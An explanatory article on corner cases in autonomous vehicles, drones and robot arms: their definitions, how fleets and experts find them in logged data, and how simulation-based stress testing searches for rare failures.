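# Corner cases in autonomous robots: how they are found, detected and handled

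## What is a corner case?

A corner case is a rare or unanticipated situation that an autonomous robot handles safely only if its designers have given it specific attention. Lost cargo on a motorway can be a corner case for a self-driving car, as can an unmapped power line for a delivery drone or a pan lying on a sofa for a household robot arm. Designers base requirements and training data on a limited sample of places and days, so a robot working in uncontrolled surroundings will meet some situations outside that sample. Many engineers call these situations edge cases. Some authors distinguish between the two terms, but Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found that the literature uses them interchangeably and reviewed both together. "Corner case" can therefore refer to either unless a particular definition is being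 discussed.

### From sensors to motion

Engineers often build a robot's software as a chain of modules. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a delivery drone. A perception module uses sensor data to estimate the drone's state and surroundings, a prediction module infers how other agents will behave, a planning module decides what to do, and low-level controllers drive the propellers to follow the plan. A self-driving car can have the same chain, ending in steering and brakes. The paper's other example, a robot arm that helps around the home, instead uses a single learned policy, which is a trained model that turns camera observations directly into robot actions.

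The architecture affects how a corner case appears. In a chain of modules, an engineer can often tell which one failed. Sun glare that hides a pedestrian is a perception problem, while a driver who swerves across lanes without signalling is a problem for prediction and planning. Errors also pass downstream, so if the perception module misses the pedestrian, the planner will plan as if the road were empty. An end-to-end policy has no intermediate outputs to inspect. If it has learned to associate cooking utensils with kitchen backgrounds, it may fail when a pan is on a sofa, and an observer will see only the arm reaching for the wrong object.

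Designers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) under which a system is designed to work. A robotaxi operator might restrict its cars to one city and to dry weather, a drone operator might set a maximum wind speed, and the makers of a robot arm might assume a certain table height. Leaving the domain is also a problem, but it is comparatively easy to handle because designers can list the limits and check many of them directly. Corner cases also occur inside the domain, as Rahmani and colleagues point out. They become more pressing when a developer wants to widen the domain, because new roads and seasons bring new corner cases.

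### Broken parts and insufficient designs

The car industry takes much of its vocabulary for corner cases from the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug, on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. But a vehicle that relies on sensors and complex algorithms can behave dangerously even when every part works as built, because the design is not good enough for the situation.

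ISO calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as a failure to define what the car should do at a hand-held stop sign, or a performance limit, where a component cannot do what the situation requires. The standard covers specification gaps in the whole vehicle and in its electronic elements, as well as performance limits in those elements.

An insufficiency can have no visible effect for years until a triggering condition exposes it. A triggering condition is a feature of a situation that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system that has no fault. For example, a car driving west at sunset may keep its speed towards a pedestrian whom its detector has missed. The low sun is the triggering condition, the camera's poor handling of glare is the insufficiency, and keeping speed is the hazardous behaviour. If the camera had stopped working because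 a connector broke, the case would fall under ISO 26262. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could also be interpreted as a systematic fault, but separates the two because their remedies differ. Foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while an assistance system steers, counts as a possible triggering condition. The standard excludes cyberattacks but includes help from a remote person where that help can lead to a hazard. It applies only to road vehicles, but the distinction is easy to apply to a drone or a robot arm.

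ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. The two hazardous areas need work, and the standard's 2021 draft numbered them Area 2 (known) and Area 3 (unknown). According to *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the industry standards body ASAM, a developer has to show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe ones is low enough. An unanticipated corner case starts in Area 3, moves to Area 2 when it is discovered, and stays hazardous until a design change makes it harmless.

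### Definitions written by engineers

*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) says that corner cases can be described either by experts or directly from the limits of a method. Engineers who write safety arguments have mostly relied on experts' descriptions.

Later authors often start from *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019). The relevant passage, reprinted on the Safe Autonomy blog page *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), defines an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" if the system is to deal with it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative here. The situation comes up often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem, but the design and requirements process has not captured it. Kane, Black and Koopman openly accept that an edge case stops being one once it is identified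 and handled. They define corner cases as combinations of normal operating parameters. A combination is an edge case only if it is infrequent and the system cannot cope with it without special design work.

Vater, Sonntag and colleagues (2023) amended this in two places in *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case*. According to Rahmani and colleagues, they define an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs design attention because it is a boundary case of one parameter, and a corner case as a rare situation that results from a combination of normal parameters. "Novel" covers new things on the streets that quickly stop being rare, and "boundary case" distinguishes edge cases from corner cases.

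Standards bodies make a similar distinction, but their definitions differ. A German–American specification of 2019, quoted on Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), describes a corner case as two or more parameter values, each within the system's capabilities, that together form a rare and challenging condition. In its definition of an edge case, the challenge comes from the extreme value or mere presence of one or more parameters. BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in a British vocabulary, had nearly the same wording in January 2020. By October of that year it read "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" and no longer mentioned the system's capabilities. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) likewise refers to a single rare value. Under the earlier wording, the same snowy junction can be a corner case for one car and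 routine for another, whereas under the later wording it depends only on how often such junctions occur.

### Definitions that software can compute

A definition based on design attention is of little use to a program that searches large amounts of video. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed that a corner case is an object of a relevant class, in a relevant location, that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. Their proposed detector predicts each camera frame from the preceding ones and compares the prediction with the actual frame. A second network labels every pixel by class, so the system can check whether the poorly predicted pixels belong to a relevant object and lie near the car's path. An aircraft appearing in the sky or a pedestrian behaving erratically far away is unpredictable but irrelevant, so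 neither counts as a corner case. One limitation is that the list of relevant classes is fixed. Bolte and colleagues included only mobile objects, which make up eight of the 19 classes their network distinguishes, so a fallen tree would not count.

Another proposal from machine learning replaces the yes-or-no conditions with a score. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct answer, $\hat{y}$ the answer the model gives, $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$ the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) and $w(x, y, c)$ a weight for how much the error matters in the context $c$ of the task. For a model that chooses among classes, the input is a corner case if even the best available answer has an expected relevance-weighted loss above a threshold $\tau$:

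$$\min_{\hat{y}} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\; w(x, y, c)\; \ell(\hat{y}, y) > \tau$$

Suppose a dim shape in the car's lane has a 30% chance of being a pedestrian and a 70% chance of being a shadow. Either mistake has a loss of 1, but a missed pedestrian has a weight of 10 and needless braking a weight of 1. Answering "shadow" then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the image is a corner case because even the lower expected loss, 0.7, is above the threshold. If the same shape were far from the road and both weights were 0.1, the lower expected loss would be 0.03, and the image would not be a corner case.

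The score depends mostly on the weights, which someone has to choose. Halving the weight on needless braking lowers the first image's score to 0.35, below the threshold, although nothing on the road has changed. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) criticizes this ambiguity and the dependence on a particular model. A deployed system also has only its own estimate of $p(y \mid x)$. A network that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object will compute a low expected loss for it, so the score can miss the inputs it is meant to detect.

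Schmidt and colleagues drop relevance altogether. A new observation $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case for them if and only if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \approx 0$$

They then split such observations by what is unfamiliar. In a semantic corner case the label is new and the unfamiliar pixels fill only part of the image, while the image as a whole still looks like the training data: an airplane, for a model trained on a street dataset that contains none. In a covariate corner case the labels are familiar, $P_{\text{train}}(y) > 0$, but the whole input looks different, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \approx 0$, as when fog covers an ordinary street. (Their "semantic corner case" differs from a semantic anomaly, the usual name for a situation made of familiar objects whose combination or context is misleading.)

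With this definition, no expert has to list scenarios in advance. But what counts as a corner case then depends on the dataset. Once fog images are added to the training set, fog is no longer a corner case, whether or not the model has learned to drive in it. The formula also can't be applied literally, because a finite set of images gives probability zero to every image outside it, including one taken a second later on the same street. A working detector therefore needs a smoothed estimate. Schmidt and colleagues use distances to the nearest training examples or a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with a threshold that someone must again choose.

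Phil Koopman, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has since also moved towards a definition based on training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he counts as an edge case anything under-represented in or missing from the training data, however common it seems to people. He adds that if a self-driving car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met an edge case. Under this definition, a company can't excuse an embarrassing incident as merely rare, but developers have no way to recognise an edge case before the error happens. His examples are more useful than the definition. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop-sign pole and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a stick both involve a person, a pole and a sign. In the first case the car stops and then goes once the way is clear, while in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign.

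### Levels from pixel to scenario

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into levels by how hard they should be to detect, starting with single pixels. The right-hand column shows how Schmidt and colleagues map these levels onto their own two categories.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues | Category in Schmidt and colleagues |
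|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A few pixels, or most of the image | Dead pixels; a leaf on the windshield; overexposure at a tunnel exit | Covariate |
| Domain | The general appearance of the world | Piles of snow; driving on the left after the Channel Tunnel | Covariate |
| Object | A single unfamiliar thing | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walker | Semantic |
| Scene | Known objects in unusual numbers or places | A demonstration; a traffic jam; a tree across the road | Semantic, if the model is sensitive to location |
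| Scenario | A pattern over several images | Overtaking a cyclist; a first railway crossing; a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | Partly outside both |

The scenario level has three subdivisions. Risky scenarios are familiar but could still end in a collision (the cyclist). Novel scenarios are unfamiliar but add no danger (the railway crossing with open gates). Anomalous scenarios are both unfamiliar and dangerous (the person behind the trailer).

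The levels are a good guide for recording test data, but they don't match ISO's categories. Dead pixels after a camera has fallen are a hardware fault, which ISO 26262 covers, whereas overexposure in an intact camera is a performance insufficiency. Counting corner cases by level therefore mixes broken parts with inadequate designs. The order of the levels also indicates little about danger, since a leaf over the wrong part of the lens could hide a child.

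### Four situations, five verdicts

The four situations below show where the definitions disagree. The papers discuss only some of these situations, so most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Situation | Kane and colleagues | Vater and colleagues | Bolte and colleagues | Relevance-weighted loss | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road, low sun, heavy traffic, a pedestrian | Edge case only if the mixture is rare and needs special design work | Corner case, by combination | Yes, if the pedestrian's movement is unpredictable | Yes, if glare leaves the model unsure | Yes, unless the training data include such scenes |
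| The first e-scooters | Doubtful: uncaptured, but soon not rare | Edge case, by novelty | Yes, if the rider's movement is unpredictable | Yes, if the model is unsure; no, if it is confidently wrong | Semantic, until scooters enter the data |
| A traffic jam | No | No | No: slow cars are predictable | Usually no | Only if the data lack jams |
| A child hidden behind a parked car | No, once designers have provided for it | Corner case at most | Only when the child appears | Only if the task includes people out of sight | No, judged on the single image |

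The icy road example comes from the 2019 paper. Designers should expect each of its conditions, so the paper treats the combination as an edge case only if it affects the system's behaviour in a new way. Safe Autonomy contrasts it with ice in a tropical climate, a corner case that designers had thought impossible. Whether the icy road deserves attention therefore depends partly on the car, and an engineer cannot decide by looking at the road alone.

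Vater and colleagues added the word "novel" to their definition because of e-scooters, as Rahmani and colleagues explain. E-scooters may be everywhere within months of their arrival, so a definition that required rarity would have excluded them while cars were still misjudging them. They are also hard to fit into a fixed list of classes, because a rider may look like a standing pedestrian but move like a cyclist. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, lists "standing pedestrian traveling 20 mph" as an example of an ordinary object with new attributes. A perception model that labels the rider a pedestrian makes only a small error, but it becomes dangerous when the prediction module then predicts walking speed.

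Researchers disagree about whether a traffic jam is a corner case, because the label depends on what people find out of the ordinary. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour jam as a collective anomaly, a case of known objects in unusual quantity. Schmidt and colleagues object that the existing BMW and Daimler cars that drive themselves under limited conditions do so only in traffic jams. The objection holds because Breitenstein and colleagues say they follow the definition of Bolte and colleagues, under which a slow, predictable queue should not count as a corner case.

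The hidden child is the most dangerous of the four and the hardest to define from sensor data. Images of streets with parked cars are very common in datasets, so the scene has a high probability under the training data. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and call such cases "observability" cases, in which the system has to infer the missing information from earlier images or from prior knowledge, such as the rule that one drives slowly past parked cars because children can appear. They leave these cases to future work. The three conditions of Bolte and colleagues do hold once the child steps out, but by then it is too late to slow down in advance.

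Low density therefore neither implies harm nor is required for it. A strange object on a distant roof, for example, has a low density but no bearing on safety. For safety work, the definition based on design attention is the better guide because it ties the label to something that people have to do. However, it gives no number that a computer could compare with a threshold, so researchers who build detectors keep returning to prediction error, loss and density as stand-ins.

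### A changed world and an unsure model

Researchers often blame failures on out-of-distribution inputs, which are sensor data unlike the data used to train a learned component. Sinha and colleagues note that "out-of-distribution" has no agreed precise definition, and they distinguish two ideas within the term.

A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ in training, $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, and the one the robot now works under, $P_{\text{test}}(x, y)$. In a covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. In a label shift, the mix of answers changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. The relation $p(y \mid x)$ can also change, as when a drone's actuators wear out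 and a learned model of its dynamics becomes inaccurate.

Functional uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a trained model $f$ gives a reliable output $f(x)$ for a particular input $x$. It can be high even without distribution shift ($P_{\text{test}} = P_{\text{train}}$), because a finite training set represents rare inputs poorly. It also depends on what the robot does with the output. An error of a few centimetres in estimated height may not matter while a drone cruises but may matter a great deal when it lands.

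A company that moves its fleet to a new city needs to know how far the data distribution has shifted, which it can estimate from many samples. But an average over the city can't show whether a car's model is competent on the current frame, which the car must assess as it approaches a junction.

### Find, detect, respond

Before deployment, developers have to find corner cases by searching recorded data, through expert analysis or by generating them in simulation. They can then design the robot to handle these cases or train it on them.

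The robot must then detect the corner cases its developers missed. A runtime monitor checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases in which it raises an alarm, limits how sensitive it can be. For example, a delivery drone that landed at every unusual shadow could not complete its deliveries.

After an alarm, the robot must respond. It can switch to a fallback, the behaviour a system uses when normal operation can no longer be trusted. For a car, this often means reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The robot can also request remote assistance, where a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation while the robot keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, that person steers or brakes directly. Or the robot can attempt recovery, a return to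 a state from which the task can continue. Sinha and colleagues add a slower loop, in which developers retrain the models offline on situations the robots have encountered in service.

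## How are rare situations found in recorded data and by expert analysis?

Rahmani and colleagues divide methods for finding corner cases into data-driven and knowledge-driven. Data-driven methods search recordings for perception-related cases, which mislead the software that reads the sensors, or for trajectory-related cases, which challenge prediction, planning and control. Knowledge-driven methods start from experts' understanding of the system and can identify situations that no vehicle has recorded.

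### From a trigger to a retrained model

A large fleet produces more video than anyone could upload or watch, so software on each vehicle selects what to keep. A trigger is a rule that saves a stretch of data when, for example, the car brakes hard, a person takes over, or two models give conflicting results for what is ahead. A robot arm's trigger could save data when the gripper closes on nothing. In 2021 Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running on its fleet of about a million cars, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

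Tesla, for example, used its fleet to collect images of stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Its engineers knew that their detector had trouble with these signs, partly because the boxes it drew around them flickered. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, they trained a model to spot hidden signs using images they already had, then sent it to the fleet to find similar ones. They received tens of thousands of images and used them to improve the model. The first version only had to be accurate enough to return images worth sorting, which is a lower standard than driving requires.

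A trigger of this kind can add little computation because it uses results that the car's neural network already produces. In a Tesla patent application quoted by Electrek, a small "trigger classifier" takes an intermediate result of the network and computes a score that determines whether the car transmits the data.

Developers can also run a new model silently, so that it makes predictions from live sensor data while a person or an older model controls the vehicle. If the two disagree, that is a reason to save the data. Sometimes the next few seconds show which was right. *Sure about that?*, a forum post that paraphrases a Tesla talk, describes a silent model predicting that a neighbouring car will cut in. About three seconds later, a program checks whether it did, so nobody has to label the clip. However, a silent model never controls the vehicle, so if it would have braked where the driver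 carried on, the recording shows only what happened after the driver carried on.

The saved clips then need labels, which Tesla produced by combining human annotators, radar and neural networks too slow to run in a car. Engineers retrain the model on the labelled clips and test it again. The new test must include ordinary driving, because a model that wrongly detected a stop sign in every hedge would still pass a test made only of hidden signs.

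Waymo's robotaxis have no driver who could take over, so the company relies on a model it calls the Critic. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the Critic flags poor driving in fully autonomous logs. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events as training data, and the Critic checks the result in simulation. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds feedback from riders and local communities as a source of cases. Both are Waymo's own accounts, and neither gives the share of bad events that the Critic misses.

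### Time to collision

Even after triggers have done their work, someone has to rank the clips. For perception-related cases, developers often use anomaly scores, which measure how unfamiliar an image is. For trajectory-related cases, they can use measures of how close the road users came to a crash. The best-known is time to collision:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a truck moving at 12 m/s. The closing speed is 8 m/s, so the time to collision is 40 / 8 = 5 seconds. Later, the truck has slowed to 4 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 24 m. The closing speed is now 16 m/s and the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. A filter that saves moments with a time to collision below 2 seconds would save this one. A related measure is the braking needed to avoid contact, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. It rises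 from 0.8 to 5.3 m/s², which is hard braking.

The formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed. If one car follows 5 m behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, their closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, although the rear driver would have almost no time to react if the front car braked. The formula also needs the object's position and speed. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, which has no clear outline. The formula gives no value for a pedestrian whom the detector missed. For a drone approaching a power line, the measure works if the line is on the map or in view. It is of little use for a robot arm, which has to touch objects to do its job.

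### Searching logs with words

After a strange incident, an engineer can search the fleet's recorded data for similar earlier events. One method starts from an example image. A neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the search returns the images whose numbers are closest to the example's. Another method is to search with a written description of the event.

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a test for text search with 1,000 driving logs and 10,000 written queries. A system must determine whether the described event occurs in a log, when it starts and ends, and which road users are involved. Off-the-shelf vision-language models, which process images and text together, did poorly. RefAV therefore uses a language model to translate each query into a short program built from ready-made functions. For "a cyclist overtaking a parked truck", the program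 might select all cyclists, keep those that pass another object, and then keep only those where the object is a stationary truck. Such programs are easy to inspect, but *SMc2f* (2026) notes that they take increasingly long to run when a query involves many relations, and proposes a coarse-to-fine search.

Scores in the 2026 competition on these logs were modest. The winner scored 38.50 out of 100 on the main measure, which requires a system to find the right road users at the right times and keep track of each one. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came third, with 36.38. Many errors were simple mistakes by the language model, such as swapping the two parties in a relation, choosing the wrong category, or setting a threshold so strict that nothing matched. On the team's validation data, the biggest single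 gain, from 24.04 to 31.46, came from functions that average over several frames and functions that use a vision-language model to check things a 3D box cannot show, such as the state of a traffic light.

Cao and colleagues had the best score for picking out the right moments, a balanced accuracy of 77.21%, where guessing would give 50%. At that accuracy, a search for rare events can still return mostly irrelevant frames. If it correctly classifies 77% of both the relevant and the irrelevant frames, and one frame in 10,000 is relevant, it will return about 3,000 irrelevant frames for every relevant one. People still have to review the results, or a second filter has to reduce their number first.

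### From a flooded road to a test case

Analysts can find rare situations without recorded data. In one common method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), they start with the losses to prevent and draw the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous, and then look for causes.

For a flooded road, the loss is injury or drowning, and the hazard is a car entering water too deep to cross. The planner's command to keep speed is unsafe when such water covers the lane, and a command to stop is unsafe once the car is in the water. The cause could be a perception error, a map that marks the lane as open, or a dispatcher who doesn't pass on a flood warning.

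Analysts look for the causes with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry. They apply each word in a list of guide words to a piece of information or a flow in the system and ask how it could deviate. Here the piece of information is the car's estimate of water on the road ahead.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car detects no water | Calm water at night, which reflects lidar pulses away from the sensor |
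| Less | The car takes deep water for a puddle | A dip in the road under a level surface |
| Late | The car detects the water after the last safe braking point | A hill crest, or spray from a truck ahead |
| More | The car takes a wet road for a flood | Low sun on fresh asphalt |

Analysts need specific numbers to write a test case. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) might need one second to react and then brake at a moderate 3 m/s². It would cover 16.7 m before braking and 16.7² / (2 × 3) ≈ 46 m while braking, so it must recognise the water from at least 63 m away. A test could put 40 cm of calm water in an unlit dip, with no vehicle ahead, and require the car to stop before the water's edge. A second test with a shallow puddle would check that the car doesn't stop every time it rains. The analysis can also give the fleet a new trigger for saving data, such as lidar returns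 disappearing from a stretch of mapped road in wet weather.

Lists of triggering conditions give analysts a starting point. Rahmani and colleagues describe a condition that would belong on such a list for radar, in which a wave bounces off a second surface and creates a "ghost" object where there is none. Crash reports add cases that analysts failed to imagine, but only after a crash has happened. Identifying a hazard also doesn't ensure that a robot can handle it. Xu and colleagues included flooded roads in the criteria they used to search Waymo's logs, yet Waymo has also had to recall its robotaxis over flooding.

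### Collections of rare scenes

Researchers have gathered the results of such searches into public datasets. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early one, contains 1,500 scenes selected from three existing datasets. An object counted as a corner case if it blocked or was about to block the car's path and was either of an uncommon class or an unusual example of a common one. For the largest source, which had a million scenes, software grouped lidar points into objects and discarded those that were in the background or that an ordinary detector recognised. This removed about 90% of the scenes. People then went through the rest and kept 1,057.

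The best detector of the time found only 12.8% of the corner-case objects, averaged over several standards for how closely its box had to fit, compared with 40.4% of the objects in its usual test data. That result is now four years old, and part of the drop reflects how CODA was made. The selection removed objects that a detector could already recognise, and most of what remained was traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which a robotaxi company would hardly consider unusual today. The selection software also removed all points at ground level before it looked for objects, so it could not have found a flooded road.

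Waymo's dataset tests driving plans instead of object detection. It has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds in 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and debris. In a case study of the selection method, Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of logs. Automatic rules cut these to 6,888 miles, and people then kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. For one category, "Spotlight", Waymo also used the Gemini model to search for rare objects.

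Raters first grade three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A plan that stays within the permitted distance of one of them receives that path's grade, and its score falls quickly beyond that distance. At higher speeds, the limit five seconds ahead is 1.8 m to the side. A plan 2.16 m to the side of a path graded 10 is 1.2 times the limit away, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 6.3 at five seconds. The final score averages the values at three and five seconds and never falls below 4.

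*Poutine* (2025) won the 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported the highest published score so far, 8.135, in October. Its model writes out its reasoning before planning a path, and a small trained controller adjusts how strongly that reasoning affects the plan. In November, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110 with a much simpler model that examines the parts of the camera image along each candidate path.

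These averages are a poor measure of performance in the worst scenes. Because of the floor, a model that scored 9 in four scenes out of five and failed the fifth completely would still average 8. The smaller *DriveMA* model scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the Spotlight scenes, and Sun and colleagues scored 8.768 on construction but 7.854 on cyclists. There may also be little room left for scores to rise, because when *Poutine* graded the recorded driving itself, apparently on a different set of scenes, it received only 8.13. No car carries out the plans, so the scores don't measure whether small errors would grow into large ones.

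Collections from other robots can be built from failures instead of strange scenes. RoboFail, which Liu, Bahety and Song released in 2023 with their failure-explanation system REFLECT, contains failed attempts at household tasks. Some failed because of planning errors, such as a missing step, and others because of execution errors, such as a dropped object. Each entry clearly belongs in the collection because the robot failed, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often a robot in a real home would fail in the same way.

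### Failures that nobody recorded

A trigger catches only situations that somebody thought to log. Dynamically Typed suggested half-jokingly that Tesla's 222nd trigger might be for a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, a case nobody would have written a rule for before seeing it.

Silent failures are even harder to find. If a robotaxi drives at full speed past the child hidden behind a parked car, and she happens to stay where she is, the robotaxi doesn't brake, no one takes over, and there is no time to collision to compute. A second model trained on the same data and running in the background would probably choose the same speed. A critic model that evaluates every mile could in principle flag that speed, which is an advantage over triggers. But Waymo builds its Critic and its driving model from the same underlying model, so both may miss the same dangers.

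Li and colleagues measured what their search missed by running it on scenes where people had marked the unusual objects by hand. Even when loosely fitting boxes counted as matches, the search found only 64% of the large objects and 40% of the medium-sized ones. Waymo's figure of 30% kept after human review measures how many of the finds were false, not how many events were missed. To estimate the misses, reviewers would have to watch a random sample of the miles that the rules discarded. If the rules missed one event in every 100,000 miles, finding ten of them would take about a million miles of video, or 33,000 hours at 30 miles per hour.

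## How are rare failures searched for in simulation?

Recorded data contain only situations that some robot has already met. In a simulator, developers can create new ones, repeat them exactly and let the robot crash without hurting anyone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. A search algorithm changes disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers, while the robot's software and the simulator stay fixed.

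Let $x$ be the sequence of disturbances in one run, $p(x)$ its real-world probability, $f(x)$ the resulting course of events, and $\psi$ a safety property, such as "the drone never touches a power line". A search can have one of three aims.

| Aim | Result of the search | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$ | Discovering a weakness |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The $x$ with the highest $p(x)$ among those that violate $\psi$ | Deciding what to fix first |
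| Failure probability estimation | The probability that a run violates $\psi$ | Deciding whether the robot is safe enough to deploy |

### Lowering a safety margin

Suppose a delivery drone must stay at least 2 m from a power line. If failures are rare, thousands of simulated flights in random wind may all pass, and pass results alone don't show which winds brought the drone closer to failing. Falsification therefore scores each flight by a margin instead of pass or fail. Here the margin is the drone's smallest distance from the line minus 2 m. A flight that gets no closer than 5 m has a margin of 3 m, and one that gets as close as 1.5 m has a margin of −0.5 m, which is a failure. An optimiser changes the strength and timing of the gusts, simulates the flight again, and builds on the changes that lowered the margin until the margin drops below zero.

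For more complicated properties, engineers can use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. The formula also gives them the margin, called its robustness. For example, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. With horizontal separation $d_h$ and vertical separation $d_v$, the robustness is

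$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

The formula takes the maximum because either separation alone keeps the aircraft safe, and the minimum because a single bad moment counts as a failure. At 450 feet horizontally and 160 feet vertically, the value is 60. At 450 and 80 feet, it is −20, which is a violation. The two distances have very different scales, so the larger numbers can dominate the search. Dividing each term by its limit reduces this problem, but for many quantities engineers don't know a sensible range in advance.

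The optimiser can also be a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which disturbances bring high rewards. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* uses such an agent to drive the car in front of the one under test. The agent's reward is one divided by the time headway, which is the time the following car needs to cover the gap, so it rises from 0.5 at 2 seconds to 10 at 0.1 seconds. The reward is capped at 100. In earlier work, the same framework exposed over 11,000 collisions in learned driving controllers.

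The 11,000 figure may count the same weakness many times. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, leaving others unexplored. To find others, developers can fix that failure and search again, or penalize disturbances close to those already tried.

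### The most likely failure

Some failures are nearly always available to a search. An oncoming driver can swerve into the robotaxi's lane at the last moment, and no software could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most likely path to a failure. In their method, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbance $x_t$ at each step, given the state $s_t$ of the simulation, and receives the reward

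$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a bonus for reaching a failure, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to one. The bonus has to be large enough that a failing run scores higher than an ordinary run without a failure. Adding the logarithms over a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable.

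For the drone, suppose each gust is independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. A single gust of 15 m/s adds −15² / (2 × 3²) = −12.5 to the total, compared with calm air. Three gusts of 6 m/s add only −6. If both sequences push the drone into the line, the three moderate gusts are e^6.5, or about 665, times as likely, so the search will score them higher. They are also more useful to designers, who may be able to change how the drone responds to repeated gusts.

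Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only a compiled program and couldn't read its internal state, so their search chose random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. A tree search spent more runs on branches with high rewards and added a bonus for branches it had rarely tried.

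In the simulation, pilots obeyed their first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise. The search mainly controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling given the same computing time found no near-collisions.

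The 18% measures the search's success and is a poor guide to how often aircraft would nearly collide. In almost six million simulated encounters based on the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%.

The most useful discovery involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, and the system gave them the same vertical rate to follow. They then closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. When the researchers showed this to the ACAS X team, the developers already knew about the issue and were addressing it. This is good evidence that the search can find real design problems.

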